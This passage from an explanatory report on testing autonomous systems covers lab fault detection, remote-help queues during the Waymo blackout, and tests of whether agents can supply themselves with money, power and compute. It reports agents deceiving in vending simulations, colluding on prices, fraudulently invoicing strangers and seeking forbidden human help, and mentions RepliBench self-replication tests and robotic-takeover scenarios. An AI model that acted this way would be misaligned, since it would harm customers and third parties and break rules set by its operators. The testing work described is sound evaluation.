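| 800 °C | Normal run | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 900 °C | Rack jammed before heating | 80% | 0% | No result, repeat the run |
| 950 °C | Dirty holder hid the product | 75% | 0% | No result, measure again |
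| 1,100 °C | Sample melted, no product | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With zeros in all three bad rows, the yield seems to peak near 800 °C and collapse by 900 °C. The optimiser will probably use its remaining runs between 700 and 850 °C and miss the best temperature. The correct records show a rising yield, a real failure at 1,100 °C and an untested gap between them, where the optimiser should test next.

Dismissing every zero as a fault would also be a mistake, because the laboratory would discard the result at 1,100 °C and might keep melting samples there.

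Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a real case in *La Agente Óptima*. They gave an AI agent called Óptima a robot that mixes liquids and photographs droplets, and asked it to find a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets met the surface at an angle within 1° of 65°. Óptima's program recorded every failed run as 180°, which is about as far from the target as an angle can be.

The first failure came from a request for 60% ethanol, when the equipment could only reach about 50%. After the program recorded the failure as 180°, the next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. Óptima then lowered the limit to 50%, with the operator's approval, and continued. Two more runs failed at 30–36% ethanol, close to the best results so far, and again the program recorded 180°. A human experimentalist found that the backlight had shifted slightly, which kept the software from tracing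 the edge of the droplet.

Nobody told Óptima about the backlight, but when it reviewed the results it recognised that a failed measurement should count as missing data. It proposed a new campaign that kept the 18 valid results, repeated any failed measurement up to twice, and left it out if it still failed. The best angle improved from 71.4° at the start to 68.1°. In one last experiment, Óptima chose the highest possible ethanol concentration and got 67.8°, the best result. The false scores had steered the search away from that end of the range.

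No parallel campaign ran with correct records from the start, so nobody knows how many experiments the mistake wasted. The agent repaired the data handling, and a person diagnosed the problem with the lamp. Möller and colleagues conclude that such an agent needs access to sensor readings and the state of the equipment so that it can tell a bad mixture from a bad photograph.

In a longer test, the same agent raised the yield of a chemical reaction from 30% to 59% in 23 valid experiments over five days, including unattended nights. Before it could start, a technician had to certify that the vials were in the right places. That check takes little time and prevents an invalid result that no later analysis could correct.

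### Noticing a fault

A laboratory can record the three kinds of result correctly only if it detects when something goes wrong. The Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost robot that transfers liquids, has no sensor to confirm that it has picked up any liquid. In *AEGIS*, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) warn that measurements affected by a missing pipette tip or a partly filled well are therefore recorded as ordinary results, and that the error spreads as the model learns from them. Comparable robots with pressure sensors cost $100,000 to $300,000.

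AEGIS adds a camera and software that pauses the robot when a transfer looks wrong. In a live test with five runs of each fault, the standard version caught a missing tip every time and a partial transfer of red or yellow dye three times out of five. A more thorough version, in which a vision-language model (one that interprets images as well as text) examined every well, caught all the partial transfers of dye. Of five partial transfers of water, which is hard to see from the front, the standard version caught none and the more thorough version caught one. In a laboratory that works mainly with clear liquids, this system would miss most of the silent failures.

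The robot's instructions can also be faulty. AEGIS includes a separate check of the robot's program against rules for each type of test, such as using a fresh tip for a control sample. Setty and colleagues took 11 programs from the manufacturer's tutorials and library as correct examples, but two turned out to reuse tips in a way that could contaminate the results.

LIRA, another visual checking system, inspects the scene after the robot acts. Its reported accuracy of 97.5% is how often its inspection and reasoning were right in 200 cases with deliberately introduced errors, not how often the laboratory recovered. LIRA can correct some misplaced objects by shifting them, and it may call a person for more complicated errors. If it judged 97.5% of errors correctly and the robot could repair 60% of those, a figure invented for illustration, the laboratory would recover from only about 59% of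 errors on its own. An auditor should ask for the actual repair rate.

### Recovering from a fault

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LabRobFail*, measured recovery, though only in simulation. They injected faults such as slipping glassware, skipped steps and misaligned grippers into more than 70 laboratory tasks, and recorded over 20,000 attempts. They then trained a model to detect a fault, identify when it occurred and suggest a correction.

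The model correctly judged whether an attempt contained a fault 90.8% of the time in familiar scenes, but 71.0% of the time with new objects in new scenes. Random guessing would be right about half the time. The model's accuracy in identifying when the fault occurred fell from 77.2% to 41.4%. A laboratory that buys such a monitor should therefore test it with its own glassware.

When the model supervised two robot policies, success rose by 4 to 16 percentage points on every task tested. Each rate is based on 25 attempts, so a 4-point gain is one extra success. Across all eight comparisons, successes rose from 82 to 100 out of 200 attempts, or from 41% to 50%. The consistent improvement is encouraging, but half the attempts still failed. The training data were entirely synthetic, so results on real glass could be worse.

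Until robots can repair more of their own faults, people can fix those faults remotely. Wu and colleagues, most of them at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tested this with six people who had little experience of remote control. The participants steered a robot arm with a 3D mouse while watching through a camera on its wrist. They had to finish an interrupted transfer of a vial, put back a missing vial holder, or pick up a vial the robot had dropped. An attempt failed if the arm hit something, overstretched, left its workspace or triggered its force limit.

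In 86 attempts, the success rate was 70.5% when one knob controlled all the arm's movements and 80.4% when separate keys controlled some of the rotations. With about 43 attempts for each method, a difference of 10 points could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that the separate keys saved time, about 26 seconds per repair. Even with them, about one repair in five failed, and a failed repair in a real laboratory might break the vial or knock over others nearby.

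Practice seems to help a lot. In a second experiment, eight people had to steer the arm around obstacles and line up a marker. Fewer than half succeeded in their first two attempts, but all eight succeeded on the sixth. Wu and colleagues caution that the faults they used were simplified and staged. The participants also knew what they had to repair, whereas a student woken by an alert must first find out what happened.

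A working robot can still produce an unusable experiment. After a long power loss on the International Space Station, researchers couldn't calculate the yield of an automated culture because records were missing. When a vial is dropped, the operator has to decide whether the sample has leaked, been contaminated or sat too long at the wrong temperature. If the log says only "vial returned to holder, run resumed", the optimiser could treat that sample like any other. The operator should mark the sample as suspect until someone has checked it, even if the repair took less than a minute.

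## Count human help and test what happens when it runs short

A remote operator who needs half a minute to free a stuck robot can look after many robots, as long as they don't all get stuck at once. Human help is usually measured with averages, which show little about how likely that is.

### What an intervention log can show

Suppose a hospital's delivery robot works for 200 hours in a month and completes 800 deliveries. People intervene 40 times, for 160 minutes in total, and the longest stretch without an intervention is 21 hours.

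| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions per hour | 40 / 200 | 0.2 | A five-second approval counts the same as an hour's repair |
| Mean time between interventions | 200 / 40 | 5 hours | Whether the interventions were spread out or came together |
| Support minutes per successful output | 160 / 800 | 0.2 minutes | Time spent watching the robot, and time the robot spent waiting |
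| Longest unattended run | Read from the log | 21 hours | How unusual that run was |
| Machines one person can serve | (300 + 4) / 4, explained below | 76 | What happens if several need help together |

Interventions per hour and the mean time between them give the same information, so reporting both adds nothing. Support minutes depend heavily on whose time is counted. If a staff member does nothing but watch the robot, counting that time raises the total from 160 minutes to 12,000, or 15 minutes per delivery.

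The longest run without an intervention grows with the length of the trial, even if the robot gets no better. If interventions come at random, five hours apart on average, the longest of 40 gaps will be about 21 hours and the longest of 400 about 33. The median gap, about 3.5 hours here, is a better guide to an ordinary day.

The log should record when the robot requested help as well as when help arrived. Otherwise, if a robot waits three hours for a technician, those hours count as time "without an intervention". Its unattended run should end when it stops working. The same log should include replies to a laboratory's overnight alerts and resets between a robot's attempts.

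Human help can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo driverless taxi that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Testers should check a sample of the interventions for accuracy.

### How many machines one person can serve

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called fan-out, an estimate of the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person stops attending to it, and interaction time is roughly how long the person then needs to get it going again. The share of a person's time that one robot takes up is

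attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

and fan-out is its inverse:

fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time

The hospital robot has a neglect time of 5 hours, or 300 minutes, and needs 4 minutes of help each time, which gives a fan-out of 76. A car with an ordinary driver has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is about 1.

This formula alone doesn't justify hiring one technician for 76 robots. Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction takes more effort as the number of robots rises, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. The robots may also get in one another's way. And a developer can raise the neglect time just by slowing the robot down, so that it takes longer to reach the next obstacle.

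Measuring fan-out directly is safer. The tester can add robots until the team's output stops rising, which is realistic but takes many trials. Or the tester can give one person more robots than anyone could manage and count, at regular intervals, how many are working acceptably. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood used such measurements to estimate the effort each interaction takes. That effort is hard to observe because much of it is thinking.

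The operator's trust in the robot also affects the result. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separated how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator believes it can, and found that the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle. Suppose a robot can work alone for 20 minutes and needs one minute of attention, so its fan-out should be 21. If a nervous operator checks it every 5 minutes, the same formula gives 6. A company that changes its operators or their training should measure again, even if the robot is unchanged.

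### Independence in an easy job

A low intervention rate may only mean that the work is easy. The *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007), from the US standards agency NIST, therefore rates a system's independence from humans together with the complexity of its mission and environment. Its example is a washing machine, which needs nobody during a cycle, though few people would call it highly autonomous.

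One of ALFUS's measures of independence is human intervention time divided by mission time. For the hospital robot this is 160 minutes out of 12,000, or 1.3%, compared with 0% for the washing machine. ALFUS also covers how much of the plan people made in advance, the operator's workload, and whether the system can identify the right person to contact.

The 2007 framework left many of its scales undefined, so two testers could give the same robot different ratings. It is still a useful reminder to describe the task and conditions alongside any intervention rate, since a robotaxi's conditions, for example, can change within an afternoon.

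### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. When a car's confidence is low, it sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can go. The assistant advises the car but doesn't take over the driving.

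Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the outage, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But the outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation from human assistants. The assistants fell behind, and some cars waited while traffic built up around them. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small.

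Waymo (2026) gave this timeline in a filing to the state regulator. Some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. Requests climbed well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

The city's records suggest the trouble began earlier and lasted longer. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. Later, a stopped car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a unit on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue. Between roughly 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, with one call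 lasting 53 minutes. They spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line in total, most of it on hold.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending service stops new trips, but cars already on the street still have to park or return to their depots past the same dark traffic signals.

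According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and the rest ended when someone retrieved it. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had at first treated the number of stops as confidential.

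KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were in the area. They appear to have counted each stop as a separate car, when each car stopped about twice on average.

The 96% is limited reassurance because a car that waited 40 minutes and then drove on counts the same as one that waited two. But some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals, since a car stuck in ordinary traffic for two minutes can also count. Working out how much of the congestion Waymo caused would require the duration and location of each stop. At a city hearing in March, the company declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

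### A failure of the cars or of the operation

Some experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the assistants. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of self-driving vehicles, thought instead that Waymo couldn't deal with so many cars needing help at once, which he called an "operational management failure" in a report by Fortune. He didn't think the cars' software had failed, and he said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began.

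Waymo's later account mostly supports him. The same software had handled dark traffic signals when there were few requests for help, but many cars got stuck when the assistants couldn't keep up. However, the software also decided when to ask for help, and part of Waymo's remedy was to make the cars ask less often during a blackout. Either less cautious cars or more assistants would probably have prevented the problem.

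Smith, a legal scholar, adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary written soon after the event, that poor sorting of requests can make delays worse than the shortage alone would. Pictures from that evening show some robotaxis blocking others. If the front car in a line is tenth in the queue for help, the cars behind it stay stuck even if they are helped first.

Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane has reached a safe state. A car that correctly recognises it needs help can still stop unsafely, for example by blocking an ambulance instead of parking at the kerb with its lights flashing.

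### How a queue forms

In an invented example, a company has 1,000 cars and 10 helpers. Each request takes a helper half a minute, so all ten can answer 20 a minute.

On an ordinary day, each moving car requests help once every 100 minutes. The fleet makes 10 requests a minute, half of what the helpers can handle, so cars seldom wait long.

In a blackout, each moving car asks once in 10 minutes. If all the cars were moving, they would send 100 requests a minute, five times what the helpers can answer. The backlog grows, but a car that is already waiting doesn't send new requests, so the number of requests falls as more cars stop. It levels off when the cars still moving send exactly 20 requests a minute:

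moving cars / 10 = 20, so moving cars = 200

The other 800 are stuck. The helpers release 20 cars a minute, so each car is stuck for about 800 / 20 = 40 minutes.

| | Ordinary day | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Each moving car asks once in | 100 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Cars moving | Nearly all | About 200 |
| Cars held up | About 5 | About 800 |
| Time held up per request | About half a minute | About 40 minutes |
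| Requests answered | 10 a minute | 20 a minute |

About half the fleet is standing still after the first ten minutes. Clearing the backlog takes about an hour once the lights come back on, because the helpers have 800 cars to release while the moving cars keep sending ordinary requests.

The blackout barely shows in the intervention log, because the helpers can answer only twice as many requests as usual. If it lasts six hours in a 30-day month, the average for the month rises from 10 answered requests a minute to 10.08. A buyer who sees only that average can't tell that four fifths of the fleet stood still for an evening.

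Fan-out gives a better warning, but only if the tester calculates it for the emergency. On an ordinary day, fan-out is (100 + 0.5) / 0.5 = 201 cars per helper, so ten helpers seem able to handle about 2,000 cars. In the blackout, it falls to 21 cars per helper, or 210 for all ten.

The company could hire more helpers or make the cars ask less often. With 20 helpers, 400 cars would keep moving and the others would wait about 15 minutes. If each car asked half as often, the original ten helpers would also keep 400 moving, but the others would wait 30 minutes because the helpers would release them no faster than before. Keeping the whole fleet moving would take at least 50 helpers, or, with the original ten, cars that asked no more than once every 50 minutes.

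Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If each request took half a minute, the assistants could keep up as long as each car asked for help no more than once in about 21 minutes. Nobody outside the company can check how close it normally comes to that limit. Senator Markey's office asked seven developers of driverless vehicles how often remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to answer.

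At the March hearing, city supervisors also worried that some of the assistants work in the Philippines. Waymo told Markey's office that the average signal delay was 250 milliseconds for its overseas staff and 150 for those in the United States. That extra tenth of a second could matter when a situation changes quickly, but it makes no difference to a car that has been waiting for minutes. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, raised a more relevant problem when she told KQED that the company's support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for disasters.

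### What changed in 2026

Waymo's filing describes two changes to address the queue. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so managers can act sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives apologised and described a new system for sorting urgent problems, but they couldn't say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges.

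California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved new rules for autonomous vehicles in April. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of a closed emergency zone within two minutes. They must also report immobilised vehicles, and the DMV can limit the size of a fleet. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

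These rules would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on one call. But the 30-second limit applies to calls from first responders, not to requests from cars, so the company in the invented example could answer every fire captain immediately and still have 800 cars waiting. An order to leave a zone also does little good if each car needs individual help before it can move.

Other measures were still under discussion. In April, the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) asked what further reporting and safety protocols to require. *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026) describes a bill on standards for remote operators and local technicians. In August, the bill was awaiting a vote in the State Assembly.

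Single events continued to disrupt several cars at once. Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, and the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, several cars got stuck on flooded streets and Waymo paused its service (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). When heavy rain was next forecast, the company agreed to pause beforehand (St. Clair, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, 2026). The reports don't establish whether a shortage of remote assistants contributed to either disruption.

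Pausing before a storm is a safe stop for a whole fleet, and much better than leaving cars in the water. But it makes the service unavailable in heavy rain, so an operator should include those hours when it reports how often customers could get a ride.

### A test of shared support

A tester can't turn off a city's traffic lights, but can simulate the fleet and its queue of help requests. The simulation needs data from the operator's logs on how often machines request help, how long each answer takes, and how many helpers are on duty at the quietest hour of the week.

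The tester then picks a failure that would affect many machines at once. For cars, this could be traffic signals going out, a flood or a faulty map update. For 500 office agents, it could be a changed login page that makes every agent ask for approval on the same morning. Some failures also affect the human helpers, such as when Waymo's own facilities lost power.

The simulation should run with and without the failure, and with several levels of staffing. Removing helpers only on an ordinary day can be very misleading. In the invented example, removing three of the ten helpers would make almost no difference on an ordinary day, so the support gap would be close to zero. In the blackout, the same cut would reduce moving cars from 200 to 140 and lengthen the wait from 40 minutes to about an hour. One run should have no helpers, because a mobile network can fail along with the lights.

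The cap on helpers has to be strict. If engineers leave their desks to answer requests during the test, they hide the shortage, unless the operator can show that they would also be available at three in the morning. In each run, the tester records:

- **Backlog:** the number of unanswered requests in each minute, and the longest wait.
- **Safe stops:** how many of the machines that got no answer stopped where they did no harm, and how many blocked something. An office agent should save its work and release any files it has locked.
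- **Time to react:** how long the operator took to notice the surge and to suspend the service. In San Francisco, by Waymo's account, the suspension came about 55 minutes after requests surged.
- **Recovery time:** how long it took after the failure ended for waiting times to return to normal.

The tester should send the simulated requests to real helpers at least once, since people under pressure may approve things without reading them. The tester can include requests that a careful helper would refuse and count how many the helpers approve.

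A simulation also can't show whether a dispatcher will reach anyone by phone. SFMTA has asked regulators to require tabletop exercises, in which the people responsible talk through an emergency, and on-road exercises if a city requests them. Koopman suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. A drill with 20 cars and one helper would test the phone line, the parking and the retrieval crews without disrupting a city.

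The operator should repeat the test before it enlarges the fleet. If the invented company doubled both its cars and its helpers, the wait in a blackout would still be about 40 minutes, and every ratio in its reports would stay the same. But 1,600 cars would be standing in the streets instead of 800, and ambulances would have no more room to get around them than before.

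## Test whether a system can keep itself supplied with money, power and computing

A robotaxi fleet with enough helpers still needs someone to pay them, charge the cars and run the servers. Testers usually give a system money, power and computing, and seldom record whether it wastes them.

To keep itself supplied, a system has to use its resources carefully, detect when they are running out, and obtain more by permitted means. These abilities need separate tests, because a delivery robot that plans short routes can still misjudge its remaining charge and stop in a corridor.

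| Ability | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Careful use | Run the same tasks with the full supply and with half of it | Tasks completed with half the supply, divided by tasks completed with all of it |
| Noticing a shortage | In some runs, make the supply drain faster without announcing it | Share of shortages the system reports while it can still act, and false alarms in the other runs |
| Obtaining more | Leave one permitted way to renew the supply | Share of runs in which the system renews it in time without breaking a rule |

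Before the run, the tester lists the permitted ways to get money, power and computing. If an agent renews its budget in 18 of 20 runs but does so in 6 of them by billing a customer twice, only the other 12 count as successes, and it scores 60%. A separate set of runs should offer no permitted way to get more of these resources, so that the correct result is a safe stop.

Most published tests involving money report only a final balance, which combines all three abilities. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent runs vending machines at several sites, also measures separate parts of the operation, because it is hard to tell from a final result why an agent succeeded or failed.

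### A simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson, founders of the AI-testing company Andon Labs, gave agents a simulated vending machine to run in *Vending-Bench* (2025). Each agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine, so if it does nothing, its money runs out after 250 days. It looks for products online, e-mails wholesalers and sets prices. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates daily sales from the price, weekday, season and weather. A second program does the physical work of restocking the machine and collecting the cash when the agent tells it to.

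The score is the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task reached $844 in five hours. But only one of Sonnet's runs ended with more than $500 in cash. In the run with the highest score, it noticed when the machine ran low but spent money badly by repeatedly ordering new products instead of using what it already had in storage.

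Its shortest run went wrong because it tried to stock goods that hadn't arrived. It then announced that the business was closing, and when the $2 fee kept appearing, it tried to contact the FBI.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and counts only the money in the bank. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard with an average of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The record has risen by about $822 a month. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, about four times GPT-6 Astra's average, but that figure doesn't come from an actual run.

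A high balance doesn't show that the agent earned the money by permitted means. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 behaved deceptively in the simulation, that Opus 4.8 was an improvement, and that Claude Fable 5 was worse than Opus 4.8. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that, in a version with competing machines, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. A real shopkeeper who agreed prices with competitors could face prosecution.

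### A real shop, and the people who stocked it

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office in 2025. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs' employees restocked it and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as its wholesaler.

The shop lost money. The agent could notice a shortage, since it monitored its stock and reordered when supplies were low. It was much worse at using money carefully. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and customers talked it into discounts. It also missed chances to make more money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

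Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the business switched to newer models, largely stopped having loss-making weeks, and expanded to New York and London. The agent could see what it had paid for each item and was instructed to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Because the models, tools and instructions all changed, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

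People still did a lot of the work. They approved purchases, delivered goods and stacked shelves, and Andon Labs bought a machine for engraving the metal cubes. People also stopped the agent from making bad deals. For example, it planned a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and dropped the plan only after a staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

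Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real machines with total sales of more than $14,000. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. The company charged agents a fee for help with ordering and restocking, which is good practice because the accounts then include some of the cost of human labour.

One incident was close to an accidental withdrawal test. Staff handled refunds by hand, and when they didn't reply for a while, the agent in charge wrote pages of notes about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and created many pointless tasks. It had noticed that help was missing, but it only needed to tell the customers about the delay and wait.

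Newer models did better with vending machines, and by the end of 2025 the best could run a real one at a profit, according to Andon Labs' account as summarised in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026). In April 2026 Andon Labs put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Both businesses had to cover rent and wages, and both were still losing money in September.

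On most days, customers at the café make fewer than ten purchases, and on many of those days the model costs at least as much to run as the café takes in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). The San Francisco agent also relies on people to manage its staff. When it recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, people reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*).

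### Why simulated businesses do better

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three current models each started five real businesses, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people supplied each business with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, payment processing and web hosting.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
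| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

The systems were ranked by profit, and all three lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything because it lost the least, and a program that spent nothing would have beaten it. To test whether an agent can obtain money, the tester should report revenue separately or charge a running cost, such as the vending machine's $2 a day. Faisal also writes that the rules allowed no human help, but that Astra asked for it 21 times. A full report would include whether anyone answered.

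The simulated vending business turned $500 into about 31 times as much, but it had a year, while the real businesses had 77 hours. Many human founders would also lose money in their first three days, and nobody compared the systems with people on the same budget.

The biggest difference is probably how customers arrive. In the simulation, a formula generates buyers every day, whereas all 12 real sales came through paid advertisements. An office vending machine, the real business in which agents have made a profit, also has customers nearby. The simulation therefore seems a reasonable guide to managing stock when demand is steady, but a poor guide to finding customers.

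Real customers can also be much harder for an agent to handle. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded it to give away its entire stock.

The pressure to earn can lead agents to break rules with real people too. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents had 72 hours to make as much money as possible. One, using Qwen 3.8, invoiced strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. The testers voided the invoices, and total revenue was zero. If anyone had paid, the fraud would have raised the agent's score on a test that measured only revenue.

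### When power returns but the experiment doesn't recover

Money usually runs down over days, but power can stop without warning. The Modular Open Biological Platform (MOBP), an automated culture system on the International Space Station, grew microbes that converted a substance derived from plastic, and it took and preserved samples. After a power interruption, its program could resume an operation or skip it. Its records were incomplete after a long power loss.

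As Wang and colleagues describe in their review of laboratories in space, a prolonged power loss caused interruptions and malfunctions in the equipment connecting the device to the station. The device also ran hotter than expected, possibly because of the cooling fans around it. It completed only some of its scheduled transfers. The microbes did convert the material, but although the program could resume, the researchers couldn't calculate the yield because logs were missing and they had no reliable figure for the liquid delivered.

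In another experiment on the station, with human muscle tissue, the flow readings became unreliable and the temperature spiked. The team stopped the experiment after 10 of the planned 14 days and started sample preservation from the ground, and the crew put the samples in cold storage. This saved usable molecular material. People had to recognise that stopping early was the right response and carry it out.

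To test recovery on Earth, a tester can cut the power before, during and after a transfer, for a few seconds in some runs and several hours in others. An independently powered recorder should log the time, temperature and volumes delivered. If the device restarts after 9 of 10 outages, finishes its schedule after 6 and produces a usable measurement after 4, its recovery rate is 40%, because only usable measurements count as recovery. Counting restarts would give 90%.

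### Robots that charge themselves

Robots can already recharge or replace their own batteries when people have provided somewhere to do it. Robot vacuum cleaners return to a charging dock. In 2010, researchers at the Californian company Willow Garage reported that their PR2 robot could open office doors, find an ordinary wall socket and plug itself in, without any changes to the building. In 2025, the Chinese company UBTech showed its Walker S2 humanoid replacing its own battery. The robot carries two, so it can keep running during the swap.

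The PR2 depended less on a prepared environment than the Walker S2, which needs a rack of charged batteries that fit. Both need a working electricity supply, and a successful demonstration doesn't show what the robot would do if the socket were dead or the rack empty.

A tester can measure how carefully a robot uses power by comparing how much work it completes on a full battery and on a half-full one. To test whether the robot notices a shortage, the tester can fit a worn battery that drains faster than the display suggests. To test whether it can obtain more power, the tester can block the nearest charger and leave another one free. The score for the charger test is the share of runs in which the robot reaches a working charger before its battery runs out, without unplugging anyone else's equipment.

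Language models that control robots may have trouble keeping themselves supplied with power. *Evaluating long horizon agent performance* (2026) describes Butter-Bench, Andon Labs' test of household tasks, in which the best model scored 40% and people scored 95%. Some models produced long, dramatic texts when the battery was dying, but recognising a shortage is of little use if the robot doesn't then charge.

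### Computing that someone else pays for

Most agent tests give the model unlimited, uninterrupted computing. Even DuMateBench, which includes network faults, leaves the connection to the model intact. Vending-Bench 2 is a partial exception because it charges the agent $100 per million output tokens, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*.

Leaving out the cost of computing can hide most of the spending. The seven agents in the Bottleneck Labs test used about $2,800 of model processing but spent only $360 on transactions. Processing averaged $400 per agent, when each had only $300 to run its business. If they had paid for their own processing, many would have run out of money before the 72 hours were over, even though most were idle for much of that time. The losses in *Make Me a Million-Bench* also exclude the cost of computing.

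A tester can halve an agent's token budget to measure how carefully it uses tokens, or raise the token price partway through to see if the agent notices. The agent might be permitted to get more tokens by asking the owner or switching to a cheaper approved model. Interruptions mainly test the harness, since a disconnected model can't do anything. The harness has to save the work, reconnect and avoid repeating actions such as payments.

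*RepliBench*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2025, tests skills an AI system would need to copy itself and acquire resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of 20 for the hardest versions. Much stronger models have appeared since. The tasks were separate and took place in controlled settings, so the scores don't show whether a system could keep itself running.

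### The people behind chips, data centres and power grids

An agent that earned enough to pay for its computing would still buy it from people. Chip factories move silicon wafers automatically, but TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people. Its suppliers need many more people to build and service its machines. Power grids need crews to repair lines and substations, as San Francisco's blackout showed.

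Data centres can run for some time with little human help. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three needed significant human intervention. But restarting a job on other machines doesn't repair the broken machine.

In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container of servers off Orkney, in Scotland, and left it there for two years without technicians. Six of the 855 servers failed, compared with 8 of 135 in a parallel test on land. The container held dry nitrogen, which may have reduced corrosion, and nobody was there to jostle the components. So a data centre can run for years without repairs if it has spare capacity and people keep supplying power and a network connection, but it can't replace its own servers when they wear out.

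Opinions differ widely on how soon machines could take over this work. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), superintelligent AI systems design robots and build a largely robotic economy within a few years. Davidson and Hadshar argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI would first direct human workers, and that robot factories able to build more robots would follow. Agents that hire shop staff are a small, so far unprofitable, example of AI directing human workers.

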